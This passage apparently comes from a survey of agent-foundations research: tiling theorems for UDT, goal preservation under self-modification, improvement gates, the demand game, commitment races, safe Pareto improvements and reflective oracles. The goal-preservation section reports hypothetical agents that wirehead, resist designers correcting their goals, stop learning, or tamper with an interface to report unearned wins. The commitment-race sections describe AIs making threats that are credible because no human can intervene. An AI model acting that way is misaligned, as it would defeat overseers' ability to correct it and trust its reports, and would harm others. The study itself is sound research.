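An agent that maximises expected utility can trust its later acts without proving them safe, as long as it expects them to turn out at least as well as anything it could replace them with. Suppose success is worth 10 and failure is worth 0. If the agent thinks that its present code will succeed 99% of the time and the best available rewrite 98% of the time, keeping the code has an expected utility of 9.9 and rewriting it has 9.8, so the agent keeps its code.

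According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't prove that probabilistic agents would trust themselves. Self-reference also causes trouble for these agents, because one that always knew its own probabilities exactly couldn't consistently assign a probability to the sentence "I assign this sentence a probability below ½". Paul Christiano and colleagues avoid the contradiction by letting the agent know its probabilities to any accuracy short of exactness, but no real computer could run their system.

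*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also gives up exact verification. Its design for self-improving AI requires an agent to trust its successor only approximately and for a limited time.

### When UDT has no wish to rewrite itself

Demski and colleagues proved what they believe are the first published tiling theorems for updateless decision theory (UDT). In their model, a self-modifying act fixes in advance how the agent will respond to some other observation. The agent can always pretend to perform such an act, which looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to. Any policy that involves self-modification therefore has an "effective" version, in which the agent only pretends to modify itself and then responds as the modification would have made it respond.

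Their theorem for UDT 1.1, which ranks whole policies, assumes that the problem is fair in the sense that payoffs depend only on effective behaviour. The proof is short:

1. Take any self-modifying policy. Its effective version behaves in the same way, so it has the same expected utility.
2. The effective version involves no self-modification.
3. So no self-modifying policy is better than every policy without self-modification.

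The agent described earlier gets $10 if it presses a green button on both of its turns. On the first turn, it could press green and rewire itself to press green again. But it would also get $10 if it only pretended to rewire itself and then pressed green anyway.

The theorem shows only that the agent gains nothing by modifying itself, so the agent might still do so. It also assumes that the payoff depends on effective behaviour alone, which excludes some good reasons for self-modification. If the new circuits used less electricity, for example, the robot might be right to install them. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because a UDT 1.1 agent chooses all its responses in one calculation and so never has to trust a choice that it can't predict.

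UDT 1.0 picks one response at a time and may be unsure about the others. The simpler of two theorems about it assumes that the agent has no trouble coordinating with itself. This means that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each act in that policy must also look at least as good, taken separately, as the agent's own act. Suppose the agent strictly preferred a self-modifying act. The effective version of its policy is just as good overall, so the pretended act would have to look at least as good as the real one, contradicting the strict preference.

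The button problem violates this assumption. An agent that strongly expects to press red on the other turn values red above green, although pressing green twice is the best policy. On its first turn, it would therefore prefer to press green and rewire itself to press green again. Demski and colleagues admit that their result depends too heavily on the assumption, since the agent trusts itself only because they have assumed that it thinks its own decisions are good.

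Their last theorem requires the agent to reason about its own decision rule. It makes five assumptions, which the table puts into words.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| **Limited self-modification** | A self-modifying act changes the response to one other observation, and can't force further self-modification. |
| **Fine-grained fairness** | Forcing a response is worth the same as pretending to force it and giving that response anyway. |
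| **Faith in joint argmax** | If the agent knows only that its other response will belong to the best pair of responses, it expects at least as much as the best pair is worth. |
| **Action coordination** | The agent is certain that the response that looks best on its own for the other observation also belongs to the best pair. |
| **Knowledge of decision procedure** | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, but needn't know what it will do as a result. |

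Now suppose the agent considers an act that would force it to respond with *b* to some other observation.

1. By fine-grained fairness, this is worth the same as pretending to force *b* and responding with *b* anyway.
2. That is one possible pair of responses, so it is worth no more than the best pair.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the agent can expect at least as much as the best pair is worth by choosing a suitable ordinary act now, provided its other response will belong to the best pair.
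4. By action coordination and knowledge of its decision procedure, the agent is already certain that its other response will belong to the best pair.
5. So some ordinary act is worth at least as much as the self-modifying one.

The agent approves of its later choice because of the rule that will produce it, without having to know what the choice will be. This is much closer to what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted.

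### Testing the assumptions

Demski and colleagues compare faith in joint argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They consider this almost a violation of the Vingean principle. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons tomorrow, and values pressing left at 8 and right at 3. It knows it will follow UDT 1.0, but it hasn't finished the calculation and thinks there is a 10% chance it will press right. Leaving the choice until tomorrow is then worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5. Forcing itself to press left is worth 8, so the agent rewrites itself to press left.

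An average of the values of the acts an agent might choose can't be higher than the value of the best act. An agent with consistent probabilities can therefore satisfy the assumption only if it is certain that it will choose a best act. Unless several acts are tied for best, it has to know which act it will choose.

Fine-grained fairness fails in a case where self-trust makes obvious sense. Suppose one button will pay 10 tomorrow and the other nothing, and the agent will have time by then to calculate which is which. Today it thinks the left button is 60% likely to pay. Forcing itself to press left is worth 6, and leaving the choice open is worth 10. But if the agent presses left after doing the calculation, left must be the button that pays, so pretending to force left and then pressing left anyway is worth 10, not 6. The assumption fails because only a free choice can reflect later thinking.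 The theorem therefore doesn't apply, although the agent has no reason to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues call the limit on self-modification severe. They expect it can be relaxed, but not removed for agents that learn. If a change affects infinitely many later responses, the agent will never have seen how well all of them turned out.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026) shows that if an agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, it prefers a self-modifying act by at most ε. In the example with values of 8 and 3, both the error and the gain from rewriting are 0.5. The paper uses Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's theory of agents that test hypotheses over a long series of decisions to prove that, under suitable conditions, the average error shrinks to zero.

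The agent may still change only one response at a time. Its choice in one situation must also carry no information about its choice in another. Otherwise, it may settle for a policy that isn't the best, unless it commits to trying every combination of responses infinitely often, though less and less frequently. An agent that faces a decision only once can't do this.

Garrabrant has suggested another way to improve the theorems, by letting instances of UDT communicate. In notes on this work, Demski (2025) reports that the first proof sketch was incorrect.

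### Beliefs formed before thinking

UDT judges policies by the agent's prior, which is a poor guide if the agent formed it before doing much thinking. Demski and colleagues use the term computational uncertainty for uncertainty about the results of calculations that one hasn't done. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start.

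The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker may need a long calculation to find those bets, and an agent that hasn't had time to do the calculation isn't obviously irrational to accept them. Logical induction, a theory that Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, sets a weaker requirement, roughly that nobody should be able to make unlimited money from the agent's beliefs by a method simple enough to describe and compute.

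This constrains the agent's beliefs in the long run but not at the start. An agent might start out convinced that whenever it calculates that a number is prime, the number probably isn't. The best policy according to that prior could be to bet against every such calculation. An agent that updated its beliefs would change its mind after losing enough bets, but one that stuck to the policy would keep losing.

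For UDT to act as if it had learned from its calculations, it needs a definition of what an agent observes when it only thinks. Demski and colleagues propose treating the agent's complete set of beliefs as its observation. But a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements at any time, and a statement listing all those probabilities is far longer than any statement in that set. The agent therefore has no probability for the observation it is about to make.

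Eisenstat has proposed a version of logical induction that supplies these missing probabilities. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this version, together with further consistency rules, such as that the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values, would allow a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0. They have not proved it, and an earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto to combine UDT with logical induction did not produce a tiling theorem either.

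### When an agent keeps its goals

An agent that can rewrite its code might also change its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical program that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards between 0 and 1. The program finds a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always gives 1. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future.

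| Agent | Judges the future by | Predicts its later acts from | Uses the bug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hedonistic** | The goals it will have then | Its present or its later policy | Yes |
| **Ignorant** | Its present goals | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| **Realistic** | Its present goals | The policy it will have then | No |

Suppose each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so that a utility of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The hedonistic agent assigns this value, the highest possible, to using the bug. Afterwards it has no reason to play chess, though it may try to stop anyone from restoring its old goals.

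The realistic agent considers how well its altered self would play. If it earns 0.6 per step on average when it tries to win and 0.1 when it doesn't care about winning, keeping its goals is worth 6 and changing them is worth 1. The ignorant agent assumes that it will keep playing as it does now, however it alters itself. It values both options at 6, so it might damage itself by accident.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will act optimally by its original goals. The result covers only situations the agent reaches, so the agent might install code that would act badly in situations that never arise.

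The theorem supports the common view that intelligent agents protect their goals, but it assumes that the agent knows the effects of every modification and can calculate the best policy exactly, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. It also assumes that the environment responds only to the agent's actions and not to its code, which excludes Newcomb's predictor. In such environments, even a CDT agent ordinarily has no reason to rewrite itself.

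A realistic agent would resist designers who tried to correct a bad goal. If its designers meant it to learn its goals gradually, it might rewrite itself to stop learning. Everitt and colleagues add that it might also stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers its expected utility. This is a problem for any tiling result that relies on a commitment to explore. The theorem also doesn't prevent the agent from tampering with the chess interface so that it reports wins the agent hasn't earned.

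### Recognising an improvement

A real program would have to find out whether a modification is an improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies a "gate", a program that reads an agent and a proposed replacement, always halts, and either accepts or rejects the replacement. In the simplest case, an agent scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise.

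No gate can accept every improvement and nothing else. For any gate, there is a candidate that runs the gate on its own text, outputs 0 if the gate accepts it, and outputs 1 if the gate rejects it. If the present agent scores 0, the gate either accepts a candidate that is no better or rejects one that is. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help, even if it only has to be right two-thirds of the time on each pair of programs.

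Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result that rules out general methods for deciding what programs will do. Their result also doesn't show that reflective consistency is impossible. An agent must not prefer a worse procedure to its own, but it needn't recognise every better one, so even a gate that rejects every replacement meets the requirement.

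Such an agent loses chances to improve. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, rewrites its code only when it has proved that the change raises its expected utility. Moser and colleagues show that any agent with this kind of requirement misses infinitely many real improvements, even if its proof system proves only truths. This limitation arises because many improvements have no proof, so it is separate from the Löbian obstacle, which prevents an agent from relying on proofs it hasn't seen.

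A gate can find every improvement on a limited test if it considers only finitely many candidates and runs each for a fixed time. But a series of changes that pass the test can still make the agent worse. Suppose the present agent solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly to score on the test. Its first replacement solves one task quickly, solves eight slowly and fails one. Each later replacement speeds up one more task and fails one more. After five replacements, the test score has risen from 0 to 5, but the agent can solve only five of the ten tasks.

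Each agent in the series would use the test to approve the next, without any self-reference or attempt to cheat. A longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger budget.

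## When both players predict each other

An agent that improves its own code will usually get better at predicting other agents. If the other player knows that the agent is a good predictor, this improvement can make the agent lose most of what it would have earned.

### The demand game

In a game that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011, two players each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Soares and Fallenstein consider a human who plays against an agent that follows UDT and can simulate her completely. She doesn't quite know how UDT works but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1. So she writes 9, and the agent writes 1, because any higher number would get it nothing.

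The agent might have done better if it had been worse at predicting. If the human had known that it couldn't predict her number and would write 5, she would have written 5 too.

The agent could instead have a policy of writing 5 against anyone who demands more than 5. Someone who foresees this does best to write 5. But if someone writes 9 without knowing about the policy, both players get nothing, and the agent loses the $1 it could have had. Let *s* be the proportion of people who adjust their demands to the agent's policy, and suppose everyone else writes 9. Refusing then earns the agent 5*s* dollars on average. Giving in earns it $1, because the people who adjust will write 9 as well. Refusing is better if *s* is above 0.2.

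The agent can lower the cost by refusing only some of the time. Suppose that when the other player writes 9, the agent writes 1 half the time and 5 the other half. Demanding 9 is then worth $4.50 on average, so people who know the policy still write 5, and the agent gets $0.50 on average from those who don't know it. This beats always giving in if *s* is above 1/9. People behave somewhat like this in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. According to Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, people almost always accept $5, and are more likely to reject lower offers.

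It is less clear what UDT recommends against a single human whom the agent has already simulated. If she wrote 9 because of a rumour about UDT, she would presumably have written 9 whatever this agent's policy, so refusing just loses $1. If she wrote 9 because she correctly understood how such agents behave, a policy of refusing would have led her to write a lower number. UDT's formulas don't determine which of these the agent should assume.

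Refusing also protects other agents. *Funk-tunul’s Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War*, a story adapted from a tale by Jessica Taylor, sets the demand game in a population where agents meet at random and those with higher payoffs leave more descendants. Suppose some agents in such a population always write 9, and the rest are predictors that write 1 against a 9 and 5 against each other. If *x* is the share that always write 9, these agents get 9(1 − *x*) on average and the predictors get 5(1 − *x*) + *x*. The agents that write 9 therefore spread until they make up 80% of the population, when everyone gets $1.80 on average instead of $5. If all the predictors refused, the agents that write 9 would get nothing and die out. But a predictor that gives in gets $1 more from each meeting with them than one that refuses, so each predictor does best by giving in while the others refuse.

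### When the agent can simulate its predictor

A version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor" has a similar structure. The predictor has the agent's source code but far less computing power than the agent, which has the predictor's code too. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can reason about it:

1. The agent has enough computing power to work out what the prediction will be.
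2. Once it has done so, it will treat the contents of the opaque box as fixed.
3. It will then take both boxes, because this yields $1,000 more whatever the prediction was.
4. So the correct prediction is that it will take both boxes.

The predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A UDT agent too weak to simulate the predictor could have taken one box and got $1,000,000.

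A UDT agent ignores its observations when it chooses a policy, which is why it takes one box even when both are transparent. But here the agent learns the prediction by calculating it, and an agent using UDT as usually formulated doesn't ignore the results of calculations. *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* describes a version in which both the agent and the predictor rely on proofs. The agent can prove that taking one box yields $0, but not that it yields $1,000,000. One could argue that the agent is then right to take both boxes, since its theory can't prove that the predictor's theory is consistent. It is still worrying that the agent can prove only the pessimistic statement.

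This predictor reasoned about the agent's code, and it would have reached a different conclusion about an agent that makes no use of what it learns by simulating its predictor. It therefore differs from a rock with "two boxes" written on it, although some people argue that the two are the same if the agent can calculate the predictor's answer, and that anyone should take both boxes when the predictor is a rock.

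Such an agent would do better here, but a general theory would have to specify which calculations to ignore, and UDT has no rule for when to stop thinking. An agent that ignored every calculation would be left with the policy that looked best before it had thought about anything.

### Racing to commit

In both games, the player that settles on a choice without calculating the other's choice does better, because the other player adapts to it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this can lead agents to commit as early as possible. Agents that judge acts only by their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation came about, make threats when they expect them to work and give in to credible threats from others. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out their steering wheel wins, because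 the other driver will then swerve to avoid a crash.

Here, committing "first" means committing before learning much about the other agent, not committing earlier in clock time. Each agent learns about the other gradually as it thinks, and gives in to whatever commitments of the other's it has learned about by the time it chooses. It therefore has a reason to commit early in its thinking.

Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, because the agent fixes how it will respond to everything it might later learn. Suppose two agents will play the demand game, and each can commit to writing 9 now or wait and adapt. If both wait, each gets 5. If only one commits, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. If both commit, each gets 0. These are the same payoffs as in the evolving population, and they make committing better when the other agent is less than 80% likely to commit. If each agent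 commits with a probability of 80%, both commit and get nothing 64% of the time.

Agents that only want to be treated fairly can clash too. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs think about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One considers it bullying to demand more than one's share under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

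The two standards can give quite different splits. Suppose the AIs have 12 units of some resource to share, but the second AI can use at most 6. The Nash solution gives them 6 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI 8 and the second 4, so each gets two-thirds of the most it could use. If the first insists on 8 and the second on 6, their demands add up to 14, and each has committed itself to punishing the other.

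Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may not foresee this in time to choose better commitments. They would all benefit from learning more before committing, but each benefits from committing before the others, so they may commit while still ignorant. One objection is that people seldom carry out threats that would also harm themselves. Kokotajlo answers that a program can make a drastic commitment just by changing its code, that others can more easily believe its commitments, and that some AIs may be hard to retaliate against. An AI that rushed into commitments might also accept so many other bad arguments that it could do little harm, but Kokotajlo wouldn't count on this. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

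An updateless agent could also choose a policy of learning about the other agent and adapting to what it finds, but an agent that always writes 9 can exploit this policy. Whether the policy looks good depends on the agent's prior over whom it will meet. Two agents with different priors can each choose the policy that looks best to them and still clash. Both may be reflectively consistent, since each still approves of its policy by the beliefs it had when it chose it.

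*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists commitment races among the dangers of giving AI agents the power to make binding commitments. This power can help agents trust each other, but it also helps extortionists. Ransomware, for example, works better if the hacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's data. Some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand over decisions to AI agents.

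One proposed remedy is a waiting period before commitments become binding. When it ends, each agent confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make that choice depend on what the others do. The agents would first have to accept this rule, and they might then race to commit to confirming.

### Renegotiating after a clash

Another remedy leaves the agents' demands alone but makes a clash less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the players' strategies that leaves nobody worse off, whatever those strategies were, and sometimes makes somebody better off. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over some territory could hold a lottery for it instead, with each country's chance of winning the lottery equal to its chance of winning the war.

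DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, apply this idea to programs that read each other's code. In their example, two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting, which takes place only if both assistants name the same time slot:

| | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Both assistants name slot 1** | 3 | 1 |
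| **Both assistants name slot 2** | 1 | 3 |
| **Both assistants name slot 3** | 1 | 1 |
| **The assistants name different slots** | 0 | 0 |

Players who can read each other's code may still fail to choose the same slot. Suppose the first player thinks the second player's program will probably choose slot 2 unless it faces the program "always slot 1", in which case it will choose slot 1. The first player therefore submits "always slot 1". If the second player has the corresponding belief about the first player's program, the second player submits "always slot 2", and both get 0.

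A renegotiation program adds a second stage to a player's original program, called its default:

1. Check whether the opponent is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, play the default against it.
2. Otherwise, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If both programs would replace that outcome with the same improvement, play the corresponding part of the improvement.
4. If they wouldn't, do what the default would have done.

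If both programs replace a clash with slot 3, each player gets 1 instead of 0. Being willing to renegotiate need not weaken a player's position, because DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that for every default there is a renegotiation program that the player expects to do at least as well as the default, provided the player is certain that nobody will punish them for using it.

Under similar assumptions, each player can also secure at least their lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes. An outcome is efficient if nobody could get more without somebody else getting less. In the scheduling game, this lowest payoff is 1. The players could get 2 each on average by tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2, but the theorem doesn't guarantee more than 1, even if the programs renegotiate repeatedly. In the demand game, a split of 10 and 0 is efficient, so the guarantee is 0, no more than a player gets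 from a clash.

It can also be hard to tell whether a safe Pareto improvement exists. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study this question for several kinds of commitment. They find efficient algorithms for some cases and show that others are as hard as problems with no known efficient algorithm. Even if agents could find an improvement, they may not adopt it. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that AIs or their human overseers might first lock in commitments that rule it out.

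### Payoffs that depend on more than the choice

Yudkowsky's ideal agent, Gloria, does as well as possible on decision-determined problems, where the agent's choices are the only thing about it that affects the outcome. The human in the demand game seems to respond instead to how the agent chooses. She writes 9 because the agent's number depends on hers.

A game with three programs shows the difference. Two of them are identical, use FDT and can't rewrite themselves. You design the third, and the other two can read its code. Two of the three, chosen at random, then play a Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing which opponent they face. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0.

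Suppose you submit a program that always defects. Each FDT program is equally likely to face its copy or your program. Its expected payoff is ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates, and your program gets 6. If you submit a third copy of the FDT program, all three cooperate and yours gets 5. The third copy couldn't get 6 by defecting, because the other two would defect too. An FDT agent that could turn itself into a simple defector before the others read its code would therefore do so, which means FDT isn't reflectively consistent on this problem.

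The game is not decision-determined, so the fact that defectors get 6 and cooperators get 5 doesn't show that FDT makes the wrong choice. A program's payoff depends on more than its act, because the FDT programs also respond to how that act depends on their own. For example, a contrary program might do the opposite of whatever the FDT programs do. If they cooperate, they get 5 from each other and 0 from the contrary program, for an average of 2.5. If they defect, they get 1 from each other and 6 from the contrary program, for an average of 3.5. So they defect, and the contrary program cooperates and gets 0. A program that always cooperates would have performed the same act and got 5.

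Using the wider definition of fairness doesn't clearly help. That definition lets payoffs depend on what an agent would do in situations that never arise, but determining what the contrary program would do if the FDT programs' code had a different output requires a logical counterfactual.

### No program is best against every opponent

In 1987, the game theorist Ken Binmore considered games in which the players are computer programs that exchange their code before playing. A perfectly rational program should presumably be able to predict an opponent whose design it knows in every detail. Binmore pointed out that a program can't always make this prediction and "simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

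*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both are deterministic programs that predict each other perfectly. If the first chooses heads, the second foresees this and chooses tails. But the first would foresee that too and choose tails. So no pair of choices is consistent with both programs predicting correctly and trying to win.

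No program that always halts can play Matching Pennies perfectly against every opponent. An opponent can run the program on the opponent's own text, see what it will choose, and choose whatever beats it. The program loses even though its other choice would have won. In the same way, a powerful agent could simulate a weak Newcomb predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts, so no such predictor is right about every agent. The economists Luca Anderlini (1990) and David Canning (1992) proved related impossibility results for optimal play between programs that can read each other's code.

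Barasz and colleagues find similar obstacles in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For any program, there is an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. That opponent is unfair, since it responds to the program's text. But no single program can do best even against two fairer opponents, DefectBot and TrollBot (which rewards provable cooperation with DefectBot):

| | Gets against DefectBot | Gets against TrollBot |
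|---|---|---|
| **A program that defects against both** | 1 | 1 |
| **A program that provably cooperates with DefectBot and defects against TrollBot** | 0 | 3 |

The best possible payoffs are 1 against DefectBot and 3 against TrollBot, but no program can get both. Which program is better depends on how often it meets each opponent. A program that cooperates with DefectBot loses 1 in that game but can gain 2 against TrollBot, so cooperating is better if TrollBots are more than half as common as DefectBots. Reflective consistency requires only that an agent approve of its procedure given its beliefs about whom it will meet, so the lack of a universally best program doesn't rule it out.

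Comparing only modal agents, such as FairBot and PrudentBot, is of limited use, because a program that no modal agent can exploit may still be exploitable by other programs. For example, JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because modal agents treat it and FairBot alike, but a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can. Another series of programs, the WaitFairBots, look for proofs of cooperation in stronger and stronger theories. Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot reaches mutual cooperation with none of the WaitFairBots beyond some point in the series.

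### Reflective oracles

Classical game theory avoids the contradiction in Matching Pennies by letting players randomise. If each chooses heads half the time, neither can gain by changing strategy. But the theory treats players as separate from the world they reason about. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted players that are ordinary programs in that world and can still predict each other.

Their programs can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. A question consists of a program M, which always outputs 0 or 1, and a probability *p*. It asks, roughly, whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The oracle is reflective if it follows these rules:

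- If M outputs 1 with a probability above *p*, it answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with a probability below *p*, it answers no.
- If M outputs 1 with a probability of exactly *p*, it may answer at random, with any odds.

The last rule prevents contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. Let *x* be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*. If *x* were below ½, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time, making *x* equal to 1. If *x* were above ½, the oracle would have to answer no every time, making *x* equal to 0. Only *x* = ½ is consistent. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the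 rule allows the oracle to answer at random.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle exists that follows the rules for all such questions at once. They also give a simpler proof for finite sets of questions, provided that the programs consult the oracle a limited number of times and only about questions in the set. This proof turns the set into a game with one main player per question. The player can say yes, for a payoff equal to the probability that M outputs 1, or no, for a payoff of *p*. (Extra players ensure that repeated questions get independent answers.) A player does best by following the rules, saying yes when M's probability is above *p*, no when it is below, and either, possibly at random, when they are equal. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and the players' strategies in this equilibrium give the oracle's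 answers.

A CDT agent can use such an oracle to choose between two acts, 0 and 1. Its utilities lie between 0 and 1, and u(a) is the utility of the outcome when it performs *a* and everything else stays the same. It asks whether a certain program outputs 1 with a probability above ½. That program works out both utilities and then outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

This averages above ½ exactly when act 1 has the higher expected utility, so the agent performs act 1 if the oracle returns yes and act 0 if it returns no. If the acts have equal expected utility, the oracle may return a random answer, which makes the agent's act random too.

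In Matching Pennies, let winning be worth 1 and losing 0, and let act 1 be heads. If the second player chooses heads with probability *q*, the formula gives *q* for the first player. If *q* were above ½, the first player would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails, and *q* would be 0. If *q* were below ½, the first player would always choose tails, so the second would always choose heads. So *q* must be ½. By the same reasoning, the first player also chooses heads half the time, with the randomness in both players' choices coming from the oracle's answers.

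The same holds for any number of players. Each agent does what is best given how the others behave, so together they are in a Nash equilibrium. A CDT agent still has reasons to rewrite itself, though. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, dividing the payoffs by 3 puts them between 0 and 1, and defecting is then better by ⅓ whatever the other player does. With defection as act 1, the formula gives ⅔, so two identical CDT agents defect and get 1 each in the original payoffs, even though each can predict the other perfectly.

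### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) changes how the agent models itself. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theory of an ideal learning agent, which considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones a higher prior probability. AIXI treats its own policy as separate from the environment. The paper's agents instead consider whole universes that contain them, and predict both their own actions and what they will observe.

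An agent's action is then evidence about which universe it is in, and so about what similar agents will do. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives probability *w* to universes where the other player runs the same program, and treats the two choices as independent in the rest. Compared with defecting, cooperating gains 1 in the first kind of universe and loses 1 in the second. The expected gain from cooperating is therefore *w* − (1 − *w*) = 2*w* − 1, so the agent cooperates if *w* is above ½. This is evidential reasoning, but nobody has to tell the agent how similar the other player is or show it the other player's code.

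Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent that prefers simple explanations will expect such similarities. A universe with two similar agents takes less text to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so it gets a higher prior probability. They prove that an agent with this kind of prior always expects its own policy to carry some information about its environment. But it may not expect enough information for cooperation, which in this example requires *w* to be above ½.

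The agents that Meulemans and colleagues study learn to predict accurately if the true universe is among those they consider. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains other agents that are just as complex and are predicting them. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to expand the set of universes to include ones with such agents. They prove that the agents' behaviour approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is close to the best one by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. Since the agents reason evidentially, they may still have EDT's reasons for rewriting themselves. For example, before the message arrives in Evidential Blackmail, they may want to rewrite themselves to resist it.

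### Which prediction comes true

With reflective oracles, two agents can predict each other consistently, but often in more than one way. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it. In the demand game, every pair of numbers that adds up to 10 is a Nash equilibrium. So is a pair of 10s, since neither player can get anything by changing only their own number. The rules for a reflective oracle allow all of these results, so the same two programs could split the money equally, split it 9 to 1 or get nothing, depending on which oracle they use.

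A similar choice arises for programs that search for proofs. Two DupocBots cooperate and two CupodBots defect, though either outcome would be consistent for either pair. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* concludes that the user of a program that predicts other programs needs to specify which self-fulfilling prediction they prefer. The user should give the program a list of acceptable outputs, ranked from best to worst, and the program should try to prove the highest-ranked one it can.

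In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two such programs could both rank mutual cooperation above mutual defection. In the demand game, though, one player would rank a 9–1 split first and the other a 1–9 split. Barasz and colleagues list this as an open problem. The natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between them into a coordination or bargaining game, but provide no way to settle it.
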